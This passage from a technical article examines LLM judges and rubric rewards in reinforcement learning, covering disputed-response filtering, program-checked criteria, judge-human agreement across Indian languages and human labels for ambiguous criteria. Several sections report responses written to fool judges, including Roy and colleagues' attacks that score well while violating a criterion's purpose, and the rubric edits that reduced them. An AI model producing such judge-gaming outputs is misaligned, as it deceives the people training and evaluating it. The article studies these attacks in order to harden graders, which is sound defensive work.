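Dropping disputed responses seems to have mattered more than weighting by confidence. With one pair of judges, excluding the disputed responses, about 5% of the rollouts, raised the HealthBench score from 0.307 to 0.347. Confidence weights alone, tested with another pair, gave 0.330, below the best single judge. GPT-4o-mini graded the benchmark and was also a judge in the second pair, so some of the gain could reflect its own preferences, although training with GPT-4o-mini as the only judge showed no such advantage. A developer could apply the same idea to single criteria by ignoring only the verdicts on which judges disagree, but Liu and colleagues tested it only on whole-rubric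 scores.

### Replacing the judge with a program

Some criteria have an answer that a program can check. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model extracts a value from the response and a program compares it with the correct one. For the criterion "States the correct maximum dose", the model would extract the dose stated in the response and the program would check it. The model never sees the correct value, so it can't copy that value instead of reading the response. A judge still scores the criteria that need interpretation.

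Yu and colleagues trained a model on questions about images, using three training datasets. Averaged over 15 benchmarks, it scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than a model rewarded only for correct final answers. The programs may not account for all of these gains, because the method also added criteria about intermediate steps, stretched scores that were close together, and gave no reward to responses that failed an essential criterion.

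A separate test removed only the program. Accuracy on ordinary responses was about the same with it (95.0%) and without it (95.3%), but the program reduced undeserved credit:

| Type of faulty response | Wrongly credited with the program | Wrongly credited without it |
|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5% | 15.1% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Plausible but wrong | 5.6% | 7.1% |
| Written to fool the judge | 18.0% | 21.2% |

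A test on ordinary responses would not have shown this benefit. The differences are small, but training can reinforce false positives. The test measured scoring errors, not their effect on training.

A program's check is reliable only if the information it uses was extracted correctly. Among responses written to fool the judge, criteria checked by a program received undeserved credit more often (21.4%) than those left to a judge (13.7%).

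Many criteria don't concern a specific value that a program could extract from a response. Programs could check 61% of the criteria in the data that Yu and colleagues used to train their judge, most of which concerned questions with known answers. Han and Kim also planned to move criteria to code, but their editor found that none of the 75 criteria matched any of the four available programs, which detected faults such as repetition and cut-off endings. Replacing criteria with code would therefore suit those about a dose or a word limit, but not those about tone.

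### Why agreement between judges can miss human judgment

LLM judges may agree because they recognize quality or because they share a mistaken idea of it. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations. Five LLM judges and three people scored 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Of the three criteria, task quality covered requirements that a rater could verify, while the other two were more subjective.

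The last column below is an added calculation. It applies the square-root formula from the first section to the first two columns, which gives the correlation to expect if people and judges measured the same quality with independent errors:

| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
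| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

On the two subjective criteria, judges agreed with one another about as well as people did, but their agreement with people was 58% and 66% of the agreement between people. For task quality, the figure was 88%. Random error can't explain the gap, because it would also lower the agreement between judges. The judges seem to share a standard that differs from the one people share.

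An average of several people's scores contains less random error than one person's score, so a judge correlates better with the average. On task quality, comparing judges with the average of all three people raised their correlation from 0.42 to 0.52, which would make them look better than people. To keep the comparison fair when they needed an average, Mukherjee and colleagues left one person out and compared both that person and the judges with the average of the other two.

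Adding judges helped, but with diminishing returns. On linguistic acceptability, the study's extrapolation implies that an unlimited number of similar judges would reach a correlation of about 0.40 with the average of two people, compared with 0.43 for a third person. On hallucinations, the gap would be even smaller. On task quality, two judges were enough to match a person.

The contrast between subjective and verifiable criteria rests on only one verifiable criterion. The gap between judges' agreement with one another and their agreement with people also varied by language, from large in Bengali to very small in Telugu.

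Training a judge on human ratings may not solve the problem. In a separate test on health advice, three models initially used only a third as much of the scale as people did. Fine-tuning made them use about as much as people, but their average correlation with human ratings rose only from 0.08 to 0.13.

Agreement between judges is also a poor guide to how easily a model could exploit a criterion. Roy and colleagues had a language model write responses that would score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. An attack counted as successful if the judge gave the response at least 7 out of 10 and a second model, which did not see the score, confirmed the violation. Two rubrics from earlier methods had nearly the same alpha between judges (0.58 and 0.56), but attacks succeeded 33% of the time against the first and 52% against the second.

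Roy and colleagues then rewrote criteria in response to successful attacks, for example by adding a sentence about what should not earn credit. In the painkiller rubric, "Give no credit for mentioning alcohol without advising against it" would rule out the answer that only discusses alcohol and the liver. These edits reduced the attack success rate from 46.4% to 36.0%, while alpha fell only slightly, from 0.531 to 0.519. When they allowed alpha to fall to 0.488, the success rate dropped to 29.9%.

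The edits made the rubric harder to exploit but did not help judges predict which response people would prefer (65.0% before and 64.9% after). The attack figures are approximate, because people confirmed only about 73% of the violations the second model reported.

### Which human labels settle a disagreement

The SummEval experiment suggests that disagreement between judges is still useful for finding ambiguous criteria. But the judges' verdicts can't show which reading of a criterion is right. Han and Kim recommend deciding that with a small set of human labels or the original instructions to annotators.

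Human labels are most informative on responses that pass under one reading of a criterion and fail under another. Suppose some judges take "reassuring" to mean calming, while others take it to mean calming without understating the risk. Both groups will pass a kind and accurate answer, so a human label on it doesn't help identify the right reading. A label on "a single glass is unlikely to hurt you" does help, because the first group will pass that answer and the second will fail it for understating the risk.

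A few such labels can be enough. If a person follows the intended reading on 80% of these responses, the majority of 15 independent labels will match it more than 99% of the time. At 70%, the majority will match it 95% of the time. If the labels split about evenly, people probably don't share a reading.

The labels should come from people whose standard the criterion is meant to express, such as the pharmacists who wrote it, and those people should judge each answer on that criterion alone. Knowing which of two answers someone prefers doesn't show how they interpret "reassuring", because they may have preferred that answer for its warning.

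People can also label a random sample of responses on which the judges all agreed, to find mistakes that all the judges share, as with the criterion about follow-up questions. If at least three people label some of the same responses, the developer can compare a judge with a person in the way Mukherjee and colleagues did. After rewriting the criterion, the developer should compare the judges with people again on new responses, because the revised wording may fit only the examples that prompted it.
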